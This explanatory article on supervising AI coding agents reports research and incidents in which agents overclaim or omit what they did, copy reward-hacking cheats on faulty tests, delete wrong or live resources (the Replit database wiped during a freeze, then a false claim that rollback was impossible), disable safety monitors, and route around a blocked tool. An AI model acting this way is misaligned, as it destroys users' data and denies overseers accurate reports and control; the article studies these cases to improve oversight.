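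An agent may also claim to have checked files it never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to five jobs reviewing a folder of files, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to explain what it had covered. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it.

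In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that the review was incomplete. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers designed the jobs to be demanding, so the rates may be lower in everyday work. But all the files fit in the models' context windows, so the agents had room to read them.

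An accurate report can still leave out what the developer needs to know. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on 37 real issues from Python projects in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. They generated 4,799 questions about what had happened during the work, then had a language model answer them using different material.

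| What the model could read | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

In one task on Django, a Python web framework, the agent found that on sites with certain custom user accounts, a user's other devices could get a server error instead of a normal logout after a password change. The agent didn't convey this in its reports. More often, the report mentioned the subject but gave too little detail to answer the question.

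Any summary has to leave most things out, since a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' reports mentioned only 9.4% of their actions. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, some questions asked for details that few supervisors would want, but the reports scored 36 points below the full record even on questions that two models both rated as relevant to supervision.

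Xu and colleagues tested whether the missing facts mattered by having a model play the supervisor and write the next instruction. Restoring an omitted fact changed the instruction in 71.8% of cases. But a reminder of something already known changed it in 52.5%, so much of the effect probably didn't depend on the fact being new. In a paired comparison, the omitted fact was 18.9 percentage points more likely than the reminder to change the instruction.

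Whether the new instructions were better is less clear. The researchers inspected seven, and only one explicitly addressed the restored fact. When agents continued the work from 14 pairs of instructions, the informed version led to better behavior in four pairs and the control version in none. The experiment showed no gain in final success, but many of the issues were already fixed by then, which left little room for one.

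When Xu and colleagues asked the agent itself their questions, it scored 93.6%, so it makes sense to question an agent before closing the session, while it still has its context. But general questions may not be enough. The last stage of the experiment told the agent to assess the remaining risk, but its reports still scored 35 points below the full record on the issues it had fixed. A developer reviewing the login limit could ask which tests failed, what the agent did about each one, and whether it ran the code on two servers.

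### Running several agents at once

Hum and Marsan (2025), in *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days*, estimate that Codex wrote 85% of the app. At the peak, the engineers often had separate sessions working on playback, search and error handling. Each session returned a plan or a large diff, so the engineers always had something to review. The bottleneck moved from writing code to making decisions, giving feedback and integrating changes.

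They compare this to Brooks's law, Fred Brooks's warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Like each extra person, each extra Codex session added coordination work. It therefore makes sense to run only as many sessions as the developer can review, which may be far fewer than the computer can run.

The engineers had made review easier beforehand. They designed the architecture and built a few representative features, then told Codex to follow the same patterns. They also agreed on a plan for each larger change so they could check the diff against it. When they asked Codex to build the whole app from the iPhone version in one go, the result worked but was unreliable and not good enough to use. OpenAI reports that the finished app had a crash-free rate of 99.9%, but it doesn't report how many hours the four engineers spent on review.

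A developer can also let a team of agents divide up a task. In human groups, people may ignore a problem because each assumes that someone else will deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found similar behavior in agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both.

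With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point. The ranking changed on a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A developer can't safely predict a team's behavior from how the same model works alone.

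On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix the problem if they noticed it. Together, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Each coder had its own module to finish, and no one's module included the missed patients.

Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. The most reliable arrangement was a safety lead and a written safety specification. A group chat or reviews by other agents did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on the news task. Still, giving one agent responsibility for the whole system is easy to try. If three agents build the lockout,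 the password reset and the support staff's unlock button, one of them could also check that the combined system lets a locked-out customer back in without admitting an attacker.

Agents that can see each other's work may copy each other's shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to get past it. When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% did. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

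Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if the record had not already labeled the cheat as accepted. Handing a new problem to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes prevented most of the cheating from carrying over. A developer who finds a cheat should therefore correct the faulty test, remove the cheat from any files that other agents read, and start the next task in a new session. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in ordinary projects.

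### Ways to make reviewing manageable

The simplest remedy is to ask for smaller changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged larger agent pull requests less often. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. Hard tasks tend to take more commits, so splitting up a task may not prevent the bugs. But a small diff is easier to understand, and the developer can reject a bad design before the agent builds the rest of the feature on it.

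Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, so some changes will still have to get less attention than others. Some practitioners whose writing Agarwal, Miller and colleagues analyzed want a person to approve only the most important changes, with automated checks for routine ones. The researchers' theory predicts that this would shorten the wait for review, and that requiring human approval for everything would lengthen it. That prediction is untested, and a shorter wait wouldn't justify letting serious faults through.

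Judging risk by the files in the diff is safer than going by the task's title. An agent asked to reword an error message may also have edited the password check.

A developer can also have another agent do a first review. An agent doesn't get tired, but it may not read everything. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in folders and asked agents to review them. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to find it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects. Agents that had seen at least part of every file still missed 32.4%. The agents were reviewing whole folders, and a small pull request should be easier for them to read in full.

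Agents seem to review better when they have something specific to look for. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra search agents' reports for false or unsupported claims. It caught 59.7% of them when simply asked to find them, and 87.0%, with fewer false alarms, when the instructions described the usual kinds of false claim and told it to compare each statement with the log. The reviewers in the sepsis experiment had a much broader job and didn't reliably help, even when told to consider the safety of the whole system.

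For the login limit, the developer could ask one agent whether any route reaches the password check without going through the lock, and another whether the diff changes anything unrelated to logging in. If either agent finds no problems, the developer can check the session log to see which files it opened.

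## What should an agent be allowed to do without asking?

Even a developer who reads every line of a diff sees only the agent's final changes to the code. In June 2026, Simon Willison noticed a stray scrollbar in his project Datasette Agent. He gave Claude Code a screenshot and one sentence asking it to look for the cause in the project's dependencies, then walked away from his computer.

Willison's *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 then opened test pages in his Firefox and Safari browsers and wrote a script to search the open windows on his machine so it could screenshot the right one. It edited the application's templates to make a dialog open automatically and ran a small web server to collect measurements from the page. After Fable hit one of Anthropic's guardrails, Claude Opus 4.8 finished the job. The fix was two lines of CSS, the code that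 controls how a page looks, and the session would have cost about $12 at full price.

Willison hadn't asked for any of these steps, but they served his request and did no harm. If the agent had also read his saved passwords or sent a file to a stranger, the fix would have been the same two lines, so a person or a tool must check the agent's actions as well as its code. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a bug report. An agent this resourceful could do a lot of damage if it followed those instructions.

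### Careful with the code, less careful with the actions

Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about both kinds of check. They recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. They first removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, failed attention checks and duplicates, then another 251 that took under 13 minutes for a 20-to-30-minute survey. They removed seven more after a manual review, including one with an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". Such strict screening probably discarded some genuine answers, and it may have missed a few written by AI. Almost two-thirds of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, and half used agents every day.

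Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from close supervision to independent work. They gave high autonomy most often for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Grove, who wanted supervision to depend on a person's maturity at the particular task, might have expected the activity to matter more. It may still matter differently to each developer, since one may trust an agent with tests and another with documentation. Such patterns fall into the 70.3% of the variation that neither factor explained.

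Developers mostly stepped in to correct the agent's work. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

But they did want agents to pause before risky changes. About 65% wanted a check-in before an agent touched critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when the instructions were ambiguous. Bad experiences seemed to shape these preferences. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to pause when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

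Reviewing agents' code was difficult in itself, and only 2% of respondents generally found it not challenging. More than half had difficulty with large changes or changes to many files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

The researchers then asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, an outside service or a connected tool. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference.

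A developer needed only one of the seven habits to count towards the 61%, and some of those habits are sensible, such as approving a Python documentation lookup without studying the request. The survey also didn't cover which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. But the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types.

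Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, and didn't compensate with more safeguards. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. That gap remained after accounting for how long and how often people had used agents.

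Hearing about an incident probably doesn't make developers careless. Those who delegate more of their work may hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The answers are self-reported and were collected at a single point in time, so they can't establish cause and effect. Developers who inspected diffs were also less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

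### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs to examine how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

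These seemingly contradictory trends can both result from one change in how people supervise. A new user who is asked to approve each command can decline a bad one before it runs, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched off the prompts sees the same command only as it runs, and has to stop the agent. The experienced user is supervising differently, and may or may not be supervising less.

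Anthropic says another possible explanation is that experienced users attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have been changing a setting they never wanted. The Decoder is more skeptical of the figures and emphasizes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and the logs can't show whether anyone was watching.

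Interrupting also works better for some mistakes than for others. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, much as in the survey. A developer who sees an agent building the wrong page can stop it halfway and lose a few minutes of work, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a model judged only 0.8% to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). An agent that stopped for approval only before those actions would stop about once in 125 actions. The sample covers many kinds of work, and the model saw each action in isolation, so the rate for coding could be quite different. Still, the result suggests that most approval prompts interrupt people for things they could undo.

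People may also stop reading permission prompts when they see them often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

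In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. These limitations give less reason to doubt the drop over the session.

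### How agents fill in a vague request

The developers who wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous had good reason. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle vague instructions for operations work, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They built 69 families of tasks from real incidents and from documented tool behavior, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread. An explicit version might name the branch to delete, while a vague one would say "the old one" when several branches fit. The system and the correct action were the same across all versions of a task.

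Each agent worked in an isolated container and didn't have to ask for confirmation. A program then compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task required. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. In many of the other runs, they asked a question or stopped without acting. Among the runs in which they acted, the rate was 55.8% to 67.8%.

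Vagueness about the target did the most harm. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and within bounds. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% were, and agents changed something they shouldn't have in 75.1%. Vagueness about the action did less harm, because an agent that knew the target could often work out what to do.

Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would stay contained and 64.0% when it would reach a shared or production system. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents have an obvious question to ask when the target is missing, but not when an action is merely dangerous.

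These rates aren't predictions for everyday work, because the researchers made most of the instructions vague on purpose, simulated some of the services, and used small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini. But relying on the agent to recognize danger was clearly a poor safeguard in these tests, and a developer can name the exact target in a few words.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents making the same kind of guess at Anthropic, in examples adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged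 to a colleague.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent did serious damage even though its instructions were clear enough. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. According to Fortune (2025), it still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

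The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he declared another freeze on July 20 and that the agent broke it within seconds.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin warned the agent about the code freeze eleven times in capital letters. The Register quotes him giving the same number alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with fictional people. It is unclear what he had forbidden eleven times, but in both accounts repeating an instruction didn't work.

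When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. A model can produce an explanation like that whatever the cause was, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. The command could do so much harm because the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized. Any experiment the agent ran on the unfinished app could therefore affect real records.

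Replit responded by changing what the agent could access. Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had started separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but can't change anything.

### Forbidding, preventing and undoing

An instruction is the easiest safeguard to write, and it can cover things no program could check, such as "don't redesign the login page". But it works only if the model follows it, and it covers only what the developer thought to mention, as the missing constraints in *AM-Bench* showed. The agent also has to weigh it against everything else it has read. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The company had not determined whether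 the agents were being overzealous or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

A technical limit works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Without a password for the live database, Lemkin's agent couldn't have deleted anything there, however badly it misread the freeze. The most thorough limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can reach only the files and network addresses the developer has allowed. Anthropic says that sandboxes are safe but take work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, which helps explain why people skip them. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's August figures.

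An agent can also get around a limit on one tool by using another. On Willison's computer, macOS blocked Fable from identifying a Firefox window with one scripting tool, so Fable used a Python library instead. Many Claude Code users let the agent run any Python command without asking, which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Restricting what the agent can access is safer than listing the commands it may not use.

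When an agent's actions can be undone, nobody needs to foresee its mistakes. Anthropic lets auto mode edit files inside a project without a check, because the developer can review those edits through version control, the system that records a project's saved changes. Replit says its checkpoints now save the database as well as the code. A developer who can restore both can give the agent much more freedom between checkpoints.

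But a developer can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, and restoring yesterday's database loses today's orders. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplied software to car-rental businesses. An agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the live database, along with the backups on the same storage volume. A developer should also practice restoring the data beforehand rather than rely on the agent to say whether it can be restored, since Lemkin might easily have believed that it couldn't.

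Developers seem to want a combination of these safeguards. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Two-thirds of the 175 usable answers called for more reliable work, but 59% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing, or a way to undo it. For the login limit, the permissions might look like this:

| Action | Permission | Reason |
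|---|---|---|
| Edit the project's files and run its tests | Allow | The changes appear in the diff, and the developer can restore saved files |
| Delete and rebuild the test database | Allow | It holds only invented accounts |
| Install a new package | Ask | It brings in code that nobody on the team has read |
| Add a table to the live database | Ask, with a backup the agent can't reach | A mistake would affect every customer |
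| Read customer records or live passwords | Prevent | Nobody can undo a leak |
| Send code or data to an unlisted website | Prevent | The task doesn't require it |

With these settings, the agent would ask only a few times during the task, and the developer would be more likely to read each request properly. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on such rules because individual habits differ so much.

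They also recommend keeping a record of the agent's actions and reviewing it alongside the code, but only 20% of their respondents logged or audited what agents did. Without that review, people may not notice that something is missing until the last good backup has expired.

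## Does delegation save time, and what does it cost the person who delegates?

Briefing an agent, answering its permission requests and checking its work all take time that the developer could have spent writing the code. Delegation saves time only if

*S* + *R* + *W* < *T*

Here *S* is the time the developer spends specifying the task, *R* is the time spent supervising the agent and reviewing the result, *W* is the expected rework time, and *T* is the time the developer would need to do the whole task without the agent. *W* is the chance that the result needs fixing multiplied by the time a fix would take.

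The table compares the three briefs for the login limit, assuming a developer could build it by hand in 120 minutes. The other figures are also assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Minutes of the developer's time | One sentence | Outcome brief | Prescriptive brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the brief | 2 | 15 | 50 |
| Supervising and reviewing | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Expected rework | 54 (60% chance of 90) | 12 (20% chance of 60) | 9 (15% chance of 60) |
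| Total | 86 | 47 | 74 |

With these numbers, delegating with any of the three briefs takes less time than doing the job by hand. The outcome brief takes 13 minutes longer to write than the single sentence and saves 52 minutes of review and rework. The prescriptive brief takes another 35 minutes to write and saves only 8 more. A longer brief saves time overall only if the extra writing takes less time than it saves later. If the developer already had the design in mind and could write it down in 10 minutes, the prescriptive brief would take 34 minutes in total and be the fastest of the three.

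Small tasks leave much less time to save. If a change takes 20 minutes by hand, delegating it takes 23 minutes with a 10-minute brief, 8 minutes of review and 5 minutes of expected rework.

Under the rule, only the developer's time counts. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, quote a principal-level developer at Microsoft whose coding assignments often needed five to ten clarifying prompts and several more about errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, so one assignment could take two hours or more. The developer didn't mind, because they could review other work or go to meetings in the meantime. A developer who watched the agent the whole time would have to count those hours.

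A developer who delegates a task never finds out how long it would have taken by hand, so the time saved is easy to misjudge. This is why researchers have tried to compare similar tasks done with and without AI.

### What the trials found

The best-known comparison is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers working on 246 tasks in mature projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers used the tools of February to June 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude models.

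Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

These developers knew their projects very well, so *T* was small and the tools could save little time. They may also have needed more practice. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the only participant with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor was 38% faster with AI. Willison took the study mainly as evidence that AI-assisted development is hard to learn. One developer's result can't establish that. But the gap between people's estimates and the measured times is a good reason to distrust self-reported savings, including those from managers who say their experience carries over to agents.

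METR, the group behind the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result was statistically significant. The plausible range for the returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

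METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would forbid it for half their tasks, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown large savings. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

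Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Some developers worked on something else while the agent ran, then had to estimate how much time they had spent on each task. Others said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times weren't strictly comparable.

A reanalysis of the same data suggests that developers can partly predict when AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers made those predictions before learning whether they could use AI. Their forecasts may therefore help them choose which tasks to delegate, even if they exaggerate the total time saved.

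METR concluded that its new data provided only very weak evidence of the speed-up's size. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and tasks that participants can't choose. Both trials also predate the models developers use in late 2026, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current agents.

### More code, but how much more software?

Companies can't easily forbid half of their engineers to use agents, but they have records of what engineers produce. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that organizations merged 39% more pull requests after adopting Cursor's agent, according to Plushcap's summary of a blog post by Cursor, which sells the agent.

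Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run in a terminal, between January and April 2026. They used the records of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests those who started in early January would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The increase showed no clear sign of fading over four months. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so this is the gain from adding a terminal agent to existing AI tools.

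The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. But an engineer who spends a week in meetings will use the agent less and merge less regardless of the agent's effect, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of extra use. The main estimate has a similar weakness, because the people who chose to adopt early may have differed from the rest. It did pass one check, in which the researchers pretended that the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found no effect.

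All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They report a larger gain for Copilot CLI than for Claude Code and couldn't fully explain the difference, so that comparison in particular needs independent confirmation.

A merged pull request isn't necessarily worth anything to a customer, and agents may encourage people to split their work into smaller pull requests. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) also measured completed tasks, using records from 718 firms up to March 2026 that included lists of planned tasks and projects. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of tasks they completed didn't rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The researchers found no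 sign that larger tasks were hiding a real gain.

Much of the extra code seems to have been held up in review. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, according to Ars Technica's report on the study, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Reviewers asked for changes in nearly twice the share of pull requests, and 14% more of the workforce took part in reviewing.

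The break-even rule is therefore misleading if it counts only the time of the person who delegates. In the example above, the outcome brief saves the developer 73 minutes. If a colleague then needs 30 minutes longer than usual to review the result, the team saves 43 minutes. If two colleagues each need 40 minutes longer, the team loses 7 minutes, though the developer still feels faster.

In public projects, too, much of the gain in coding activity is lost before release. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet AI users released only 30% more software. The researchers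 didn't estimate releases for agents that work alone, so it's probably fairer to compare the 30% with the 140% increase in coding activity. The number of new apps in four app stores also rose after early 2025, but downloads and reviews didn't.

A 30% increase in releases is still substantial, and some benefits wouldn't appear in any of these counts, for example if a team used the time it saved to fix old faults or go home earlier. Wittig and Mailach (*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, 2026) found 187 different indicators of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, though individual studies typically used only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

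The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to speed, as Google's example shows. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Human developers still review the code. But in October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

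An example shows how both can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and the rest is spent choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting them. If agents made the coding instantaneous, the project would still take 70% as long as before. If they halved the coding time but added extra checking equal to 10% of the original total, it would take 95% as long, a change that would be hard to detect.

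A few weeks after that report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than overall speed. The reported interview includes no measurement that would show which explanation is right.

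### Who gains most, and does management skill help?

The results by seniority are mixed, although people with more experience of directing work should get more out of agents if working with them resembles management. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomized trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which an AI assistant raised output by an average of 26%, with the gains concentrated among juniors. That trial tested an early autocomplete tool, which helps while someone is writing code, so it makes sense that people who found writing code harder would benefit more.

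Sarkar found signs that experienced developers have an advantage when working with agents. Developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often for each additional standard deviation of work experience (a measure of how much experience varied between users). RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds that experienced developers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to discuss a plan before asking for code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the results.

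This fits the idea that knowing how to specify work is valuable, though the difference in planning was small. Experienced developers also know more about programming, so they may accept more code because they choose more suitable tasks or recognize good code faster. Accepting more code also doesn't necessarily mean producing better software.

At Microsoft, mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests at three days of use a week, and engineers below that level and managers above it had larger increases. The managers' result is weak support for the management analogy, because managers who still code tend to merge few pull requests, so one or two extra can be a large percentage increase. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

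*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tests leadership more directly. Participants led teams of AI agents in solving problems. They also led several randomly assigned groups of human followers, so that the researchers could separate a leader's effect from the luck of getting a good team. Leaders' scores with AI agents were strongly correlated with their scores with people, at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Good leaders of either kind of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams.

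The experiment tested whether AI agents could stand in for people in a leadership test. The result suggests that someone who leads people well through a problem will also lead agents well through a similar one. But no participant had to brief a coding agent on an existing codebase, notice a missing constraint or decide whether to merge a diff. The good leaders also scored higher on general reasoning, which would help with almost any task. And the study measured skill, not years in management, so it doesn't show that a former team lead has an advantage over an equally able engineer who has never managed anyone.

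Researchers could test whether leadership skill helps developers work with coding agents. They would measure developers' leadership skill first, have them complete the same coding tasks with agents, and compare people with equal programming ability. If the better leaders produced better software in less time, that would give much stronger support to engineers who say that managing people prepared them for this work.

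### What the developer may stop learning

Saving time now can also have drawbacks later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two short tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library that lets a program handle several operations at once. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used.

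Participants with the assistant scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which developers have to do when an agent's code fails. The assistant saved participants only about two minutes on average, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding or the debugging mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked about concepts, or had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, scored 65% or more. The engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

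Developers may not need to learn Trio if they will use it only once and an agent can handle it, just as few programmers today can write machine code. That argument is less convincing for code they maintain every week. The quiz came straight after the tasks and tested new material, so the experiment shows that people learned less, but not that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Participants also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect a stronger effect with agents, which leave the developer less to do, but they didn't test this.

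In a talk described by Willison (2026), the software researcher Geoffrey Litt argued that developers should "understand to participate" when agents write their code. As an agent makes larger changes, a developer's understanding of the program becomes less accurate, a problem known as cognitive debt. Developers need an accurate understanding to check for bugs, but also to think about the program. Without the right concepts, they will struggle to come up with the next idea or discuss it with the agent.

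In the login example, even if the code is flawless, a developer who doesn't know that failed attempts are now stored in a shared database won't think of using them to warn customers that someone is trying to break into their account.

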